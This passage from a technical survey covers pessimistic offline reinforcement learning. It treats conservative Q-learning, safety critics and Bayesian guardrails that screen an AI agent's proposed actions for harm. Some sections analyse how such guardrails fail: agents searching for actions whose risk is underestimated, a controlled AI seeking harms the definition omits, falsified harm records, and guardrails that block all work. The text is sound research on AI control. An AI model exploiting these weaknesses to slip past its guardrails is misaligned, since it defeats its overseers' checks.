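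The two-option table shows why. In the first column, the best option has so many records that its value can be predicted almost exactly, and the greedy rule's loss of 0.16 is far larger than the prediction error. In the second column, the best option has a single record, so its value is hard to predict and the pessimist's loss of 0.96 counts for little under the criterion. Dividing by $D$ in Jin and colleagues' theorem has a similar effect. The two papers' theorems are therefore compatible, because pessimism is optimal for someone who accepts missing a good option that the data hardly cover.

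The weighting can be too generous. Li and colleagues point out that choosing the best option is often easier than predicting its value. If one treatment works for 90% of patients and another for 10%, 50 records on each are almost always enough to identify the better one, but the estimate of its success rate is typically off by about three percentage points. They found a counterexample to a published theorem whose proof had treated the two tasks as equally hard.

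Pessimism also maximises the guaranteed value, which differs from minimising the largest possible regret. Jiang and Xie illustrate the difference with two options. For example, suppose the data put one treatment's success rate between 0.5 and 0.6 and another's between 0.3 and 0.8. A pessimist chooses the first, which guarantees at least 0.5 but could do 0.3 worse than the second. Tossing a coin for each patient guarantees only 0.4 but cuts the largest possible regret to 0.15. A hospital that has promised a minimum standard of care should prefer the first treatment, while one that wants to stay close to the best available care might toss the coin.

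### What theory had settled by 2026

For problems with a finite number $S$ of states and a finite number of actions, Chen and colleagues' November 2026 monograph gives matching upper and lower bounds. With an effective horizon of $T$ steps, pessimistic value iteration comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy's value using about

$$\frac{S\,C^*\,T^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

records, up to constants and logarithms. No method can do with substantially fewer on the hardest problems that have the same $S$, $C^*$ and $T$. Halving the permitted error takes four times as many records, and halving the best policy's coverage takes twice as many.

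Earlier proofs often reached the best rate only for datasets above a very large threshold size, which the new result doesn't require. It also covers datasets too small to estimate all the transition probabilities, because finding a good plan doesn't require an accurate model of states the plan never reaches. The proof uses a penalty based on the observed variance, as in the empirical Bernstein bound. Hoeffding-style penalties generally give worse rates.

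This settles the worst case for a given $C^*$. The monograph's result doesn't contradict that of Xiao and colleagues, who fixed the number of records for each option and let any option be the best, including the one doctors hardly tried. Fixing $C^*$ limits how rare the best policy's actions can be, and under that limit the greedy rule can fail where pessimism succeeds.

Q-learning methods save memory by estimating values directly, without building a model of the transitions. The guarantee for a basic pessimistic version grows with $T^5$ instead of $T^3$, and Chen and colleagues list as a major open question whether a method of this kind can reach the optimal rate in all cases while keeping its memory advantage. Matching bounds this precise exist only for fairly simple settings, and many problems with large state spaces remain unresolved.

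The hospital also can't calculate $C^*$, because it depends on the best policy, which the hospital doesn't know. The algorithm doesn't need $C^*$, but the regret bound does, so the hospital can't calculate that bound either. The lower bound $L(\hat\pi)$ doesn't depend on any unknown number. In the example with nine old treatments, the hospital can truthfully report that its choice works for at least 26% of patients, but a reader couldn't tell from that report that a treatment with 80% success was available.

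## Proofs for conservative Q-learning and other pessimistic critics

A hospital can't compute a separate penalty for each patient state when there are too many to count, and Bellman-consistent pessimism is hard to run with neural networks. Practitioners usually train one network, called a critic, to estimate the Q-function, and change the training to make its estimates low. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) proposed the best-known method of this kind, CQL. Its main theorem gives a lower bound only on the average value of the policy's actions, although people often describe CQL as giving one on every action's value. The difference matters to anyone who uses the critic to judge single actions.

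### Why a critic overrates actions missing from the data

Ordinary Q-learning fits the critic to a series of targets. For a record with reward $r$ and next state $s'$, the target is $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, where $\gamma$ is now the discount factor. The records contain $s'$, but they may not contain the action $a'$ with the highest estimate. The critic's value for that action is then an extrapolation from other records, and taking the maximum introduces the optimizer's curse at every step.

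The errors then spread back to earlier actions. If the critic overestimates the value of an unseen action by 10, and $\gamma=0.99$, the next round of fitting makes the estimate for the action leading to it 9.9 too high. Each step back can also add new errors. Suppose each state in a long chain offers three actions that give zero reward and lead to the same next state, and each estimate has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Taking the maximum of the three estimates adds 0.85 on average at each state, so the estimated value of a state settles at about $0.85/(1-0.99)=85$, although the true value is zero.

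Kumar and colleagues looked for this error in data from the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They compared the critic's highest estimate among random actions with its estimate for the logged action. BEAR, an earlier method, keeps the policy close to the data but puts no penalty on the critic. Its critic gave higher estimates to random actions than to logged ones, even when an expert policy had produced the data, and the gap grew during training. With CQL, the logged actions generally had the higher estimates.

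### The objective, term by term

To evaluate a policy $\pi$, CQL repeatedly finds the critic that minimises

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb E_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\frac12\,\mathbb E_{D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

Here $D$ is the dataset and $y$ is the target, meaning the recorded reward plus the previous critic's discounted estimate of the value of following $\pi$ from the next state. The squared error makes the critic fit the targets. The first average lowers the values of actions that $\pi$ would take in the logged states, and the second raises the values of the actions that doctors took. $\alpha$ sets the strength of both.

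If the critic can store a separate number for every state and action, setting the derivative to zero gives the solution

$$Q(s,a)=\bar y(s,a)-\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}-1\right),$$

where $\bar y$ is the average target and $\mu$ is the share of each action in the data. The fraction is the familiar importance weight. CQL therefore lowers an action's value if $\pi$ takes it more often than the doctors did, and raises it if $\pi$ takes it less often. A simpler version leaves out the raising term and subtracts $\alpha$ times the whole weight.

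As an example, a policy makes a single decision between two actions that are both worth 1. The actions make up 90% and 10% of the data, the policy chooses each half the time, and $\alpha=0.1$. The weights are $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$ and $0.5/0.1 = 5$.

| | Common action | Rare action | Average under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pushing down only | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
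| Pushing down and raising | 1.04 | 0.60 | 0.82 |

With both terms, the policy's estimated value is safely below the truth, but the common action is overrated.

The full algorithm must also improve the policy while it trains the critic. Kumar and colleagues therefore replace the first average with $\log\sum_a\exp Q(s,a)$, a smooth version of the maximum, which pushes down hardest on the actions with the highest current estimates. In the example, this gives values of 1.03 and 0.69.

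### What the theorems prove

For the version that only pushes down, Kumar and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\hat Q^\pi(s,a)\le Q^\pi(s,a)-\alpha\,\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t w_t\Big]+\text{sampling error},$$

where $w_t$ is the importance weight of the action at step $t$. The sampling error shrinks as records accumulate. If $\alpha$ is large enough to outweigh it, the estimate is a lower bound for every action in every logged state. This requires the policy to give each action some probability, since an action with a weight of zero gets no penalty of its own.

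Adding the raising term makes the guarantee weaker and the estimate less pessimistic. The average penalty under $\pi$ in a given state is $\alpha$ times

$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}-1\right)=\sum_a\frac{(\pi(a\mid s)-\mu(a\mid s))^2}{\mu(a\mid s)}\ge0.$$

The critic therefore underestimates the policy's value in each logged state, averaged over the policy's actions, again if $\alpha$ is large enough to outweigh the sampling error. Kumar and colleagues say that the values of individual actions may be overestimated, and they present the weaker guarantee as an advantage because learning requires only the policy's value.

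They also prove that the raising term has to use the data's action frequencies. If we raised the two actions in the example equally, and the policy took the common one 70% of the time, the policy's estimated value would be 1.04, above the true value of 1.

Summaries of the method often omit the qualification about averaging. The project page, *Conservative Q-Learning*, has the phrase "CQL learns lower-bounded Q-values" without it. *A Maintenance Planning Framework using Online and Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) goes further and claims that the lower bounds guarantee that the policy won't execute unseen actions or won't overestimate them, though no theorem in the original paper guarantees either.

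Even the bound on the average can fail at a fixed $\alpha$ when $\pi$ resembles the behaviour policy, because the $\alpha$ it requires is inversely proportional to the sum above, which is then close to zero. If $\pi$ takes the rare action 15% of the time, the margin at $\alpha=0.1$ is only 0.003, while the typical sampling error with 1,000 records and a reward standard deviation of 0.5 is about 0.016. If $\pi$ matches the data exactly, the estimate is the average recorded reward, and no value of $\alpha$ makes it a 95% lower bound.

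The critic can also overestimate a policy's value after the policy changes. The critic in the table learned its values for a fifty-fifty policy. If the policy switches entirely to the common action, the policy's estimated value is 1.04, which is too high. Another theorem rules out such overestimates when each policy update is small enough. In this example, the policy can safely move about 36% of its probability from one action to the other. Kumar and colleagues cite this theorem as the reason for training the policy with a lower learning rate than the critic (0.00003 against 0.0003).

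### What the penalty costs

Now suppose the rare action is worth 1.3, so that always taking it would be best. The policy with the highest conservative value takes it only 23.5% of the time and earns 1.07 on average, compared with 1.03 for the behaviour policy. This is a real improvement, but only about a seventh of the possible gain.

More records don't help if $\alpha$ stays at 0.1, because the penalty depends on an action's share of the data, not its count. A hospital with 100,000 records of the rare action would face the same penalty as one with ten if the action's share were the same. The margin in a lower confidence bound would shrink as records accumulate. In this example, $\alpha$ has to fall to 0.015 before the learner settles on the better action. The theory allows a smaller $\alpha$ as data accumulate, and Kumar and colleagues describe a version that divides the penalty by the number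 of matching records. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) reduces the over-pessimism by using rewards from several recorded steps in each target.

Kumar and colleagues also prove that the learned policy is at most $\zeta$ worse than the behaviour policy, with high probability. One part of $\zeta$ allows for sampling error and grows with the square of the effective horizon. If that horizon is 100 steps and rewards are at most 1, no policy's return can exceed 100. With the unspecified constants set to 1, the sampling part alone exceeds 100 unless the states the policy visits have about 40,000 records for each available action. The learned policy's apparent improvement over the behaviour policy in the data reduces $\zeta$, but the formula would give a useful guarantee for few real datasets.

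### What neural networks break

The main proofs assume that every available action appears in the data for every logged state. This assumption excludes the unseen actions that motivated the method. It also fails whenever actions are continuous, like the dose of a drug, because any dataset omits nearly all possible doses. In a table with one number per action, the objective would push an unseen action's value down without limit, since there is no data for that action to counteract the push. A neural network can't lower that value freely, because its estimates for different actions share parameters. Raising the value of a logged 10 mg dose may also raise the value of an unseen 12 mg dose.

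Shared parameters can undo the bound even in a very small linear model. Kumar and colleagues state that if a linear critic can represent the true values exactly, any positive $\alpha$ gives a lower bound on the policy's average value. In a counterexample, two actions appear equally often in the data, and the critic has one adjustable number, its value for the first action. It gives the second action a fixed value of zero, which is correct. If the target policy takes the first action a quarter of the time, the importance weight is 0.5, so CQL raises that action's value by $\alpha/2$. The second action's value can't fall to compensate, so the policy's estimated value is too high by $\alpha/8$ for any positive $\alpha$. Adding a constant feature, equal to 1 for every state and action, removes this failure.

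For neural networks, the paper's proof treats the network as linear during one small training step and needs an $\alpha$ large enough to cancel any overestimate from the fit, which nobody training a network knows. Kumar and colleagues leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work, and they didn't use the theorems to choose $\alpha$ in their experiments. In the robot tasks, they adjusted $\alpha$ automatically, reducing it towards zero whenever the gap between the soft maximum and the value of the logged actions fell below a chosen threshold. For Atari games, they used fixed values of 0.5, 1 and 4.

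Whether a trained critic errs low has to be measured. "Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning" compared predicted values with the returns that the policies actually earned on three hopper datasets. The data came from partly trained policies, with expert data added in one dataset. The table gives the predicted value minus the actual return.

| Dataset | CQL | Pushing down only | Smaller of 2 critics | Smallest of 20 critics |
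|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and expert | −43 | −151 | +3.7 million | +24,050 |
| Mixed | −11 | −23 | +15 million | +2,470 |
| Medium | −7 | −157 | +26 trillion | +885,000 |

CQL's value estimates were too low every time, but by much less than those of the version that only pushes values down. These estimates are averages over states, so they are consistent with the theorem about policy values but don't show whether the critic overestimated the values of particular actions.

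### Taking the smaller of two estimates

The last two columns of the table give results for a method that takes less computation. Scott Fujimoto, Herke van Hoof and David Meger introduced clipped double Q-learning in 2018 for learners that can run new trials. The learner trains two critics from different random starting points and uses the smaller of their estimates in every target. This "clipping" is unrelated to the clipping of importance weights. The same idea extends to more than two critics.

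For a single action, the smaller of two independent unbiased estimates is 0.56 standard deviations too low on average. But the learner then picks the action with the highest minimum, which pushes the estimate back up. With two equally good actions, the estimate is still 0.10 too low, but with ten it is 0.67 too high. A single critic would be 1.54 too high with ten actions, so taking the minimum reduces the overestimate but doesn't guarantee an underestimate.

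The calculation is also too favorable, because it assumes independent errors. Two critics trained on the same records may extrapolate in the same wrong way. If both overrate an unseen dose by 10, so does their minimum, and the next targets spread the error to earlier states. In Kumar and colleagues' results with fixed data, adding critics didn't reliably fix the overestimation. On the medium dataset, the smallest of ten estimates was over a trillion too high, far worse than the smallest of four.

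### Overestimating the probability of failure

An estimate of a cost errs on the safe side when it is too high. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, reverse the sign of $\alpha$ to train a critic that overestimates the probability of a catastrophic failure, such as a walking robot falling over. Their learner does run new trials, and the critic is used to limit failures during them. Before each step, the robot samples an action from its policy and executes it only if the estimated risk is below a threshold. Otherwise it samples again, up to 100 times. If no action passes, it takes the sampled action with the lowest estimated risk.

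The reversed objective keeps both terms, so it overstates the average risk under the policy but can still understate the risk of a single action. Suppose each action in the earlier example has a 10% chance of failure. With the same frequencies and $\alpha=0.1$, the critic estimates the risk as 5.6% for the common action and 50% for the rare one. The average estimate, 28%, is above the true average of 10%. But the robot screens actions one at a time, and the common action would pass a threshold of 6% despite its true risk of 10%. Choosing the action with the lowest estimate when none passes makes this worse, since the lowest of many risk estimates tends to be too low.

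Their main theorem limits the new policy's probability of failure after each update. In terms of the effective horizon $T$, it is at most

$$\chi+\zeta-T\Delta+\sqrt{2\kappa}\,\gamma\,T^2a$$

with high probability. Here $\chi$ is the permitted failure rate, $\zeta$ is now the sampling error in the measured failure rate, $\Delta$ is the critic's average overestimate, and $\kappa$ limits how far each update can move the policy. The last quantity, $a$, is the largest change in average risk that the new policy's next action causes in any state. With a horizon of 100 and $\kappa=a=0.01$, the final term is 14. The bound then says nothing about a probability unless the overestimate cancels almost all of that term.

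The experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested it on five simulated tasks, including steering a car around traps, pushing a block without toppling it and walking on four legs. The method cut the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better task performance. A safety critic that used several networks to measure uncertainty also reached nearly zero failures, but later in training. Even with the permitted failure rate set to zero, quite a few failures happened early on, because the critic was still inaccurate and the learner needs some failures to learn from. After about 500 episodes, the average failure rate fell below the specified limits.

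### The 2026 theory of partial coverage

The original CQL theorems describe how the estimates err, but not how many records are needed to find a good policy when the data cover only part of what policies might do. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) study that question in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* for methods that, like CQL, approximate the best policy's Q-function.

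They start by showing that three seemingly sufficient conditions are not enough, even together: the learner's list of candidate Q-functions includes the true one, the data cover the best policy well, and the list is "Bellman complete", which means that applying a Bellman backup to any candidate gives a function the learner can also represent.

A hospital version of their counterexample has two first treatments. One leads to a condition that a familiar follow-up always cures. The other leads to a condition where the familiar follow-up never works, one of two untried follow-ups always works, and the other does serious harm. Someone who knew which untried follow-up worked could cure the patient in either condition, so the optimal Q-values of the two first treatments are almost equal. They differ only by a small immediate benefit $\Delta$ for the treatment that leads to the first condition. The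 hospital doesn't know which untried follow-up works, so it needs to choose that treatment, but it can't tell from its list of Q-functions which one it is.

The records connect first treatments to later conditions only through a huge number $S$ of intermediate states. The hospital must either detect $\Delta$, which takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ records, or see the same intermediate state in two different records, which takes about $\sqrt S$ records. With $\Delta=0.01$ and 100 million states, both require around 10,000 records. With too few records to do either, the hospital can only guess, and it loses about half a recovery per patient on average, even though the Q-values differ by only 0.01. Complete treatment histories don't remove the difficulty when there are many steps.

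Liu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the form of pessimism. Suppose two candidate Q-functions are consistent with the data. The first gives action X a value of 1 and action Y a value of 0, while the second gives them 0.49 and 0.51. A common rule picks the candidate whose best action has the lowest value, then takes that action. Here it picks the second candidate and takes Y, which loses 1 if the first candidate is true. Comparing each action's own worst case selects X, which loses at most 0.02. Xie and colleagues' method uses this second approach, but it needs a Q-function for every policy it considers, and a list of optimal Q-functions doesn't provide those.

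The positive results add a condition that makes the decision easier. Either a clear gap between the best and second-best actions or a penalty for departing from a reference policy is enough. With such a penalty, Liu and colleagues prove that the number of records needed grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ for a permitted loss of $\varepsilon$, where an earlier analysis had $1/\varepsilon^4$. But the new rate, unlike the earlier one, counts the penalty as part of the loss, so the benchmark is the best policy after the penalty, which may earn less reward than the best policy overall.

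The same paper gives the first sample-size guarantee for CQL beyond the tabular case, in which the critic stores one number per state and action. The guarantee relies on Bellman completeness, which is hard to ensure by using a bigger model. Che points out that adding functions to a class never removes the true Q-function but can break completeness, because the class may be unable to represent the new functions' Bellman backups.

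## Proofs that bound the probability of harm from above

A conservative safety critic overstates a policy's risk on average but can understate the risk of a single action. A system that screens actions one at a time needs a bound that holds for each action. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derive such a bound by taking a worst case over hypotheses that fit the data. They use it in a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI system proposes and blocks it if the estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold.

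Bengio and colleagues compare the hypotheses to a committee in which one unknown member has the right theory of the world. Averaging the members' predictions can understate the risk, because the majority may be wrong. Always adopting the most alarming prediction never understates it, but allows a single member with an implausible theory to block any action. The researchers therefore take account of how well each theory fits the evidence.

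### The cautious hypothesis

Each hypothesis $i$ assigns probabilities to observations and predicts the probability $h_i(x)$ of harm, where $x$ denotes a proposed action and the situation in which it would be taken. Each hypothesis has a prior weight $p_i$, which Bayes' rule updates to a posterior weight $w_i$ proportional to $p_i$ times the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data. The cautious hypothesis is the one with the largest product $w_ih_i(x)$, and the guardrail uses that hypothesis's $h_i(x)$ as its estimate of harm.

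Suppose an AI system proposes giving a patient two drugs together, and three hypotheses remain.

| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Predicted harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 0.70 | 1% | 0.007 |
| Mild interaction | 0.27 | 20% | 0.054 |
| Severe interaction | 0.03 | 90% | 0.027 |

The weighted average is 8.8%, the cautious estimate is 20% and the plain maximum is 90%. With a threshold of 10%, the average lets the prescription through and the other two block it. With a threshold of 30%, only the maximum blocks it.

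The cautious estimate is far too low if the severe interaction is real. The theorem for independent data rules this out only eventually. If the observations are independent draws from one source, the true hypothesis's weight converges to 1, so from some point on it has the highest weight. Write $c$ for the cautious hypothesis and $*$ for the true one. After that point,

$$w_*h_c\ge w_ch_c\ge w_*h_*,$$

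because no weight exceeds $w_*$ and no product exceeds $w_ch_c$. Dividing by $w_*$ gives $h_c\ge h_*$, so the cautious estimate is at least the true probability of harm.

The proof requires a finite or countable list of hypotheses that includes the true one with a positive prior weight, and no two hypotheses may make identical predictions about the observations. It doesn't give the number of observations needed, which can be large. If 50% of patients show some blood marker and a rival hypothesis predicts 52%, it takes about 2,900 patients on average to shift the odds against the rival by a factor of ten.

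### When observations depend on earlier actions

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so its data are rarely independent. For this case, Bengio and colleagues follow the quantity $1/w_*$. If $P_j(z)$ is the probability that hypothesis $j$ gives to the next observation $z$, the average of $1/w_*$ after that observation is

$$\sum_z P_*(z)\,\frac{\sum_j w_jP_j(z)}{w_*P_*(z)}\le\frac1{w_*}\sum_j w_j\sum_zP_j(z)=\frac1{w_*}.$$

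The quantity therefore never rises on average. By Ville's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true hypothesis's weight never falls below $\delta p_*$.

The guardrail ranks the hypotheses by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all higher-ranked hypotheses. Its estimate is the highest probability of harm that any kept hypothesis predicts. If $\alpha<\delta p_*$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ this estimate is at or above the true probability of harm for every action at every time. The true hypothesis must still be among the hypotheses ranked, but the data can depend on earlier actions in any way.

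In the drug example, $\alpha=0.1$ keeps the first two hypotheses and gives an estimate of 20%. If all three hypotheses had equal prior weights, that estimate would have only a 70% guarantee. A 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ below 0.0167, which keeps the severe interaction and raises the estimate to 90%, the same as the plain maximum. A simpler bound, the largest product divided by $\delta p_*$, is 324% here and therefore vacuous.

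### Guardrails for an exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The machine has a hidden list of ten digits, each zero or one, and each arm has its own visible list. An arm's average reward is the number of places where both lists have a one, and each reward has normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The machine explodes and ends the episode if a reward exceeds a limit, which they set at the expected average reward of the best arm. Safety and reward conflict because pulling an arm whose average equals the limit causes an explosion half the time. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls and also ends if the guardrail blocks every arm. The results come from 10,000 episodes.

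| Estimate of harm | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True probability | Near zero at strict thresholds, frequent at 10% | The standard of comparison |
| Posterior average | None at strict thresholds, frequent at looser ones | Generally lower |
| Maximum over kept hypotheses, $\alpha$ near 0 | Few | Low, because it blocks almost every arm |
| Maximum over kept hypotheses, $\alpha$ near 1 | Frequent | Higher, until early explosions cut episodes short |

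The cautious hypothesis behaved much like the maximum with a small $\alpha$, although the data weren't independent.

The first row shows that a threshold for each action can be too lax even when the guardrail uses the true risk. Twenty-five pulls with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of an explosion. Keeping the whole episode's risk to 5% would require a threshold of about 0.2% per pull.

There were 1,024 equally likely hidden lists, so the theorem gives a 95% guarantee only when $\alpha$ is below about 0.00005, and no guarantee when $\alpha$ is above 0.001. With larger values of $\alpha$, the estimates still erred on the safe side much more often than the theorem guaranteed. But most of these safe-side errors came from less dangerous arms, and for arms with a true risk of 50%, the estimates were usually too low. Counting how often a guardrail overestimates risk can therefore make it look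 better than it is.

With an intermediate $\alpha$, the kept-set guardrail did about as well as the posterior average. The experiment favored the average because it drew each hidden list from the distribution the agent used as its prior. That match makes the average correct over many episodes, but nobody can arrange it for the real world.

### Pessimistic agents that defer to a mentor

An agent whose guardrail blocks every action needs a fallback. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) lets the agent defer to a mentor, who may be a human or a trusted policy. The agent collects world-models, most probable first, until their combined posterior weight exceeds $\beta$, then finds the plan with the highest worst-case reward across them. It also samples a world-model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs and calculates the reward the mentor would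 earn. The mentor chooses the action if that reward exceeds the plan's worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst-case reward of zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent probably won't be the first to cause any given event $E$. The probability that it ever does so is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w},$$

where $w$ is the prior weight of the true world-model. The proof uses a "doomsday" version of that model, which is identical until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Its prior weight is $c_E$ times that of the true model. No data can change this ratio before $E$ happens, because until then the two models make the same predictions. If $\beta$ is high enough, the doomsday model always stays in the set, and any plan that would cause $E$ has a worst case of zero. The agent then picks another plan or asks the mentor.

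The designers need a limit on how hard it is to compute whether $E$ has happened, so that the list of world-models can include the doomsday version, but they don't have to define $E$ in advance. The required pessimism is extreme. With $w=0.001$ and $c_E=0.01$, keeping the probability below 5% takes $\beta=0.9999995$. Letting the mentor act alone for a while first can raise the true model's weight and relax this requirement.

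In the long run the agent's policy earns at least as much as the mentor's, and the chance that it asks the mentor falls to zero. Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long either takes, and the agent takes too much computation to run except with very simple lists of models. In a forum post about the paper, Cohen adds that the agent might not be useful when it is pessimistic enough for people to be confident it is safe. A commenter on the post worries that it may end up always deferring.

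In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) use no prior over worlds and assume that what the mentor would do in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Even with this assumption, in the worst case an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. But if the agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and that class is learnable in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes, then both the added probability of catastrophe and the rate of asking can go to zero.

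Cohen and Hutter's theorem no longer covers a disaster once a mentor has caused it, so the agent may repeat it. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a newer agent of this kind, whose guarantee also depends on mentors never causing the bad event.

### If the true hypothesis is missing

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of the 2024 bound, argues that the guarantee is void if the true hypothesis isn't on the list. Confirming that it is means checking that the system's model of the world is good enough for safety, which is the problem the bound was meant to solve. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) makes the related point that better calibration can't recover a hazard that none of a robot's hypotheses represents.

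Bengio and colleagues have a partial answer. With independent data, the posterior concentrates on whichever hypotheses are closest to the truth. But a hypothesis that is close to the truth about the observations isn't necessarily cautious about harm, as a variation on an example in their appendix shows. Suppose a treatment harms half of patients, and the only two hypotheses put the rate at 30% and 70%. They are equally close to the truth, and as the records accumulate the posterior swings between them forever, coming arbitrarily close to certainty in each. Whenever the 30% hypothesis has more than 70% of the weight, it is also the cautious hypothesis. A guardrail with a 40% threshold would then approve the treatment, and this would keep happening however much data it had.

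A guardrail that kept both hypotheses would be safe, because 70% is above the true 50%, even though neither hypothesis is right. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) states more generally that safety still holds when the truth is missing from the set, as long as the worst case in the set is at least as bad as reality. This condition is weaker than requiring a correct hypothesis, but nobody can verify it from data when the hazard hasn't appeared yet. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) builds an agent for such cases out of deliberately imprecise hypotheses. So far the agent handles only simple problems in which actions don't change the state of the world.

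### Approximate posteriors and vague harms

Computing exact posterior weights is infeasible for any realistic list of hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate them, and say that finding the kept set is much harder than estimating the weights. They leave open how to correct for the network's errors and how to stop the agent from finding actions whose risk the network underestimates. An agent that searches many actions for one that passes is again subject to the optimizer's curse.

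*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses a safety margin to allow for approximation error. The margin works only if the error is smaller than the acceptable risk. If the acceptable risk is 0.1% and the network may be wrong by one percentage point, no estimate is low enough to pass.

Their main theorem concerns a different danger, that training produces a predictor which systematically hides risks. They argue that a large harm needs many coordinated errors, and that training which never rewards the consequences of a prediction does not favour such errors. As an illustration, they imagine 10,000 necessary errors, each with an independent 1% chance, for a joint probability of $10^{-20000}$. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the figure offers little reassurance because a single misconception could cause all 10,000 errors.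 The paper excludes harm from honest mistakes and measures safety against the ideal posterior, not the real world.

Harm also has to be defined. The 2024 paper treats it as a yes-or-no event and allows hypotheses to differ on what counts, so a plausible definition under which an action is harmful raises the estimate. This helps against tampering with the records of harm. While those records are accurate, no data can separate "harm occurred" from "harm was recorded", and with a small enough $\alpha$ the guardrail probably keeps both hypotheses. It can then block a first attempt to falsify the records, provided the "harm occurred" hypothesis counts falsification as harmful.

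Bengio and colleagues (2026) let the designers choose which event counts as harmful. They say that a definition able to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but argue that an imperfect one will do because only the guardrail uses it. This argument is weaker when the guardrail controls a second AI system with its own goals, a use proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), because that system may look for harms the definition leaves out.

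### When the bound blocks everything

The doomsday models that make Cohen and Hutter's agent safe can make a guardrail useless. Suppose the true hypothesis has a prior weight of 0.01, and a doomsday version, in which the first use of any new treatment is fatal, has a prior weight of 0.0001. After the data have eliminated all other hypotheses, the doomsday version still has about 1% of the weight. A 95% guarantee needs $\alpha$ below 0.0005, so the guardrail keeps the doomsday version and blocks every new treatment. More records of old treatments don't help. Bengio and colleagues list limiting such overcaution as an open problem and suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour.

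The 2026 design measures risk relative to doing nothing. It withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, by a set amount or more. An alarming hypothesis then blocks an answer only if it predicts that the answer would make harm more likely. But on this scale, a limit of 0.5 blocks an answer that raises the probability of harm from 1% to 2% and allows one that causes a larger increase, from 50% to 60%. A hundred answers that each add 0.05 to the log-odds would also take a 1% risk to 60%, so the designers need a separate limit on the total increase. The paper leaves open how to divide that limit among answers.

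Another approach sets the threshold from labelled examples, without any hypotheses about the world. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, shows that this can certify a guardrail for AI agents from a finite sample, though the guardrail may have to block everything. For example, the usual method needs at least 99 harmful examples to certify that a guardrail misses no more than 1% of harmful actions. With fewer, it has to block every action. The certificate also assumes that blocking doesn't change what the agent proposes next. If the agent tries something else after a refusal, records made without the guardrail may not show how often harm will get through.

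In tests on language-model agents in November 2026, making more use of predicted consequences didn't steadily improve safety. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports that guardrails that used predictions to constrain actions gave useful protection in some cases, but the benefit varied with the model and environment. The guardrails could also reduce the number of tasks completed, and they cost much more to run.

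## Experiments in bandits and simulators where the true value is known

Researchers who build the test problem themselves can calculate what any policy would earn, so they can find out how far a lower bound lies below the truth, which a hospital computing one can't. By repeating the experiment, they can count how often a bound fails, measure how loose it is and see how many good policies it rejects. One of these measures alone is not enough to judge a bound, since a lower bound of zero on a non-negative reward never fails, however loose it is. The capped bound of Thomas and colleagues was allowed to fail 5% of the time and never did in 100,000 simulations, so it could have been higher. Estimating a failure rate also takes many runs. A nominal 95% bound that really fails 10% of the time has a 12% chance of producing no failures in 20 runs.

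Researchers usually build such a problem from a dataset of labelled examples, such as letters of the alphabet described by their shapes. Each example stands for a patient, and its label is the best treatment. A simulated behaviour policy picks a label for each example, and the researchers log only the reward for that pick. They still have the true labels, so they can calculate the value of any other policy.

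### How loose the bounds are and which policies they pick

Sakhi and colleagues ran this test on 11 datasets with between 336 and 28,056 examples. They made some rewards misleading and used behaviour policies that favoured a wrong action in some situations. They measured looseness on the largest dataset, which has 18 actions, by evaluating a nearly perfect policy with a true value of about 0.80.

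They also tested each bound by using it to choose among four policies: the behaviour policy, an ideal policy and two policies learned from part of the log. Ten repetitions on each dataset gave 110 choices. The table combines the two tests.

| Method | Gap below the truth, 256 records | Gap, 16,384 records | Chose the best policy | Chose one worse than the behaviour policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efron–Stein bound, self-normalised weights | 100% | 26% | 0 | 0 |
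| Empirical Bernstein, clipped weights | 92% | 14% | 10 | 0 |
| Second-moment bound, clipped product | 36% | 5% | 35 | 0 |
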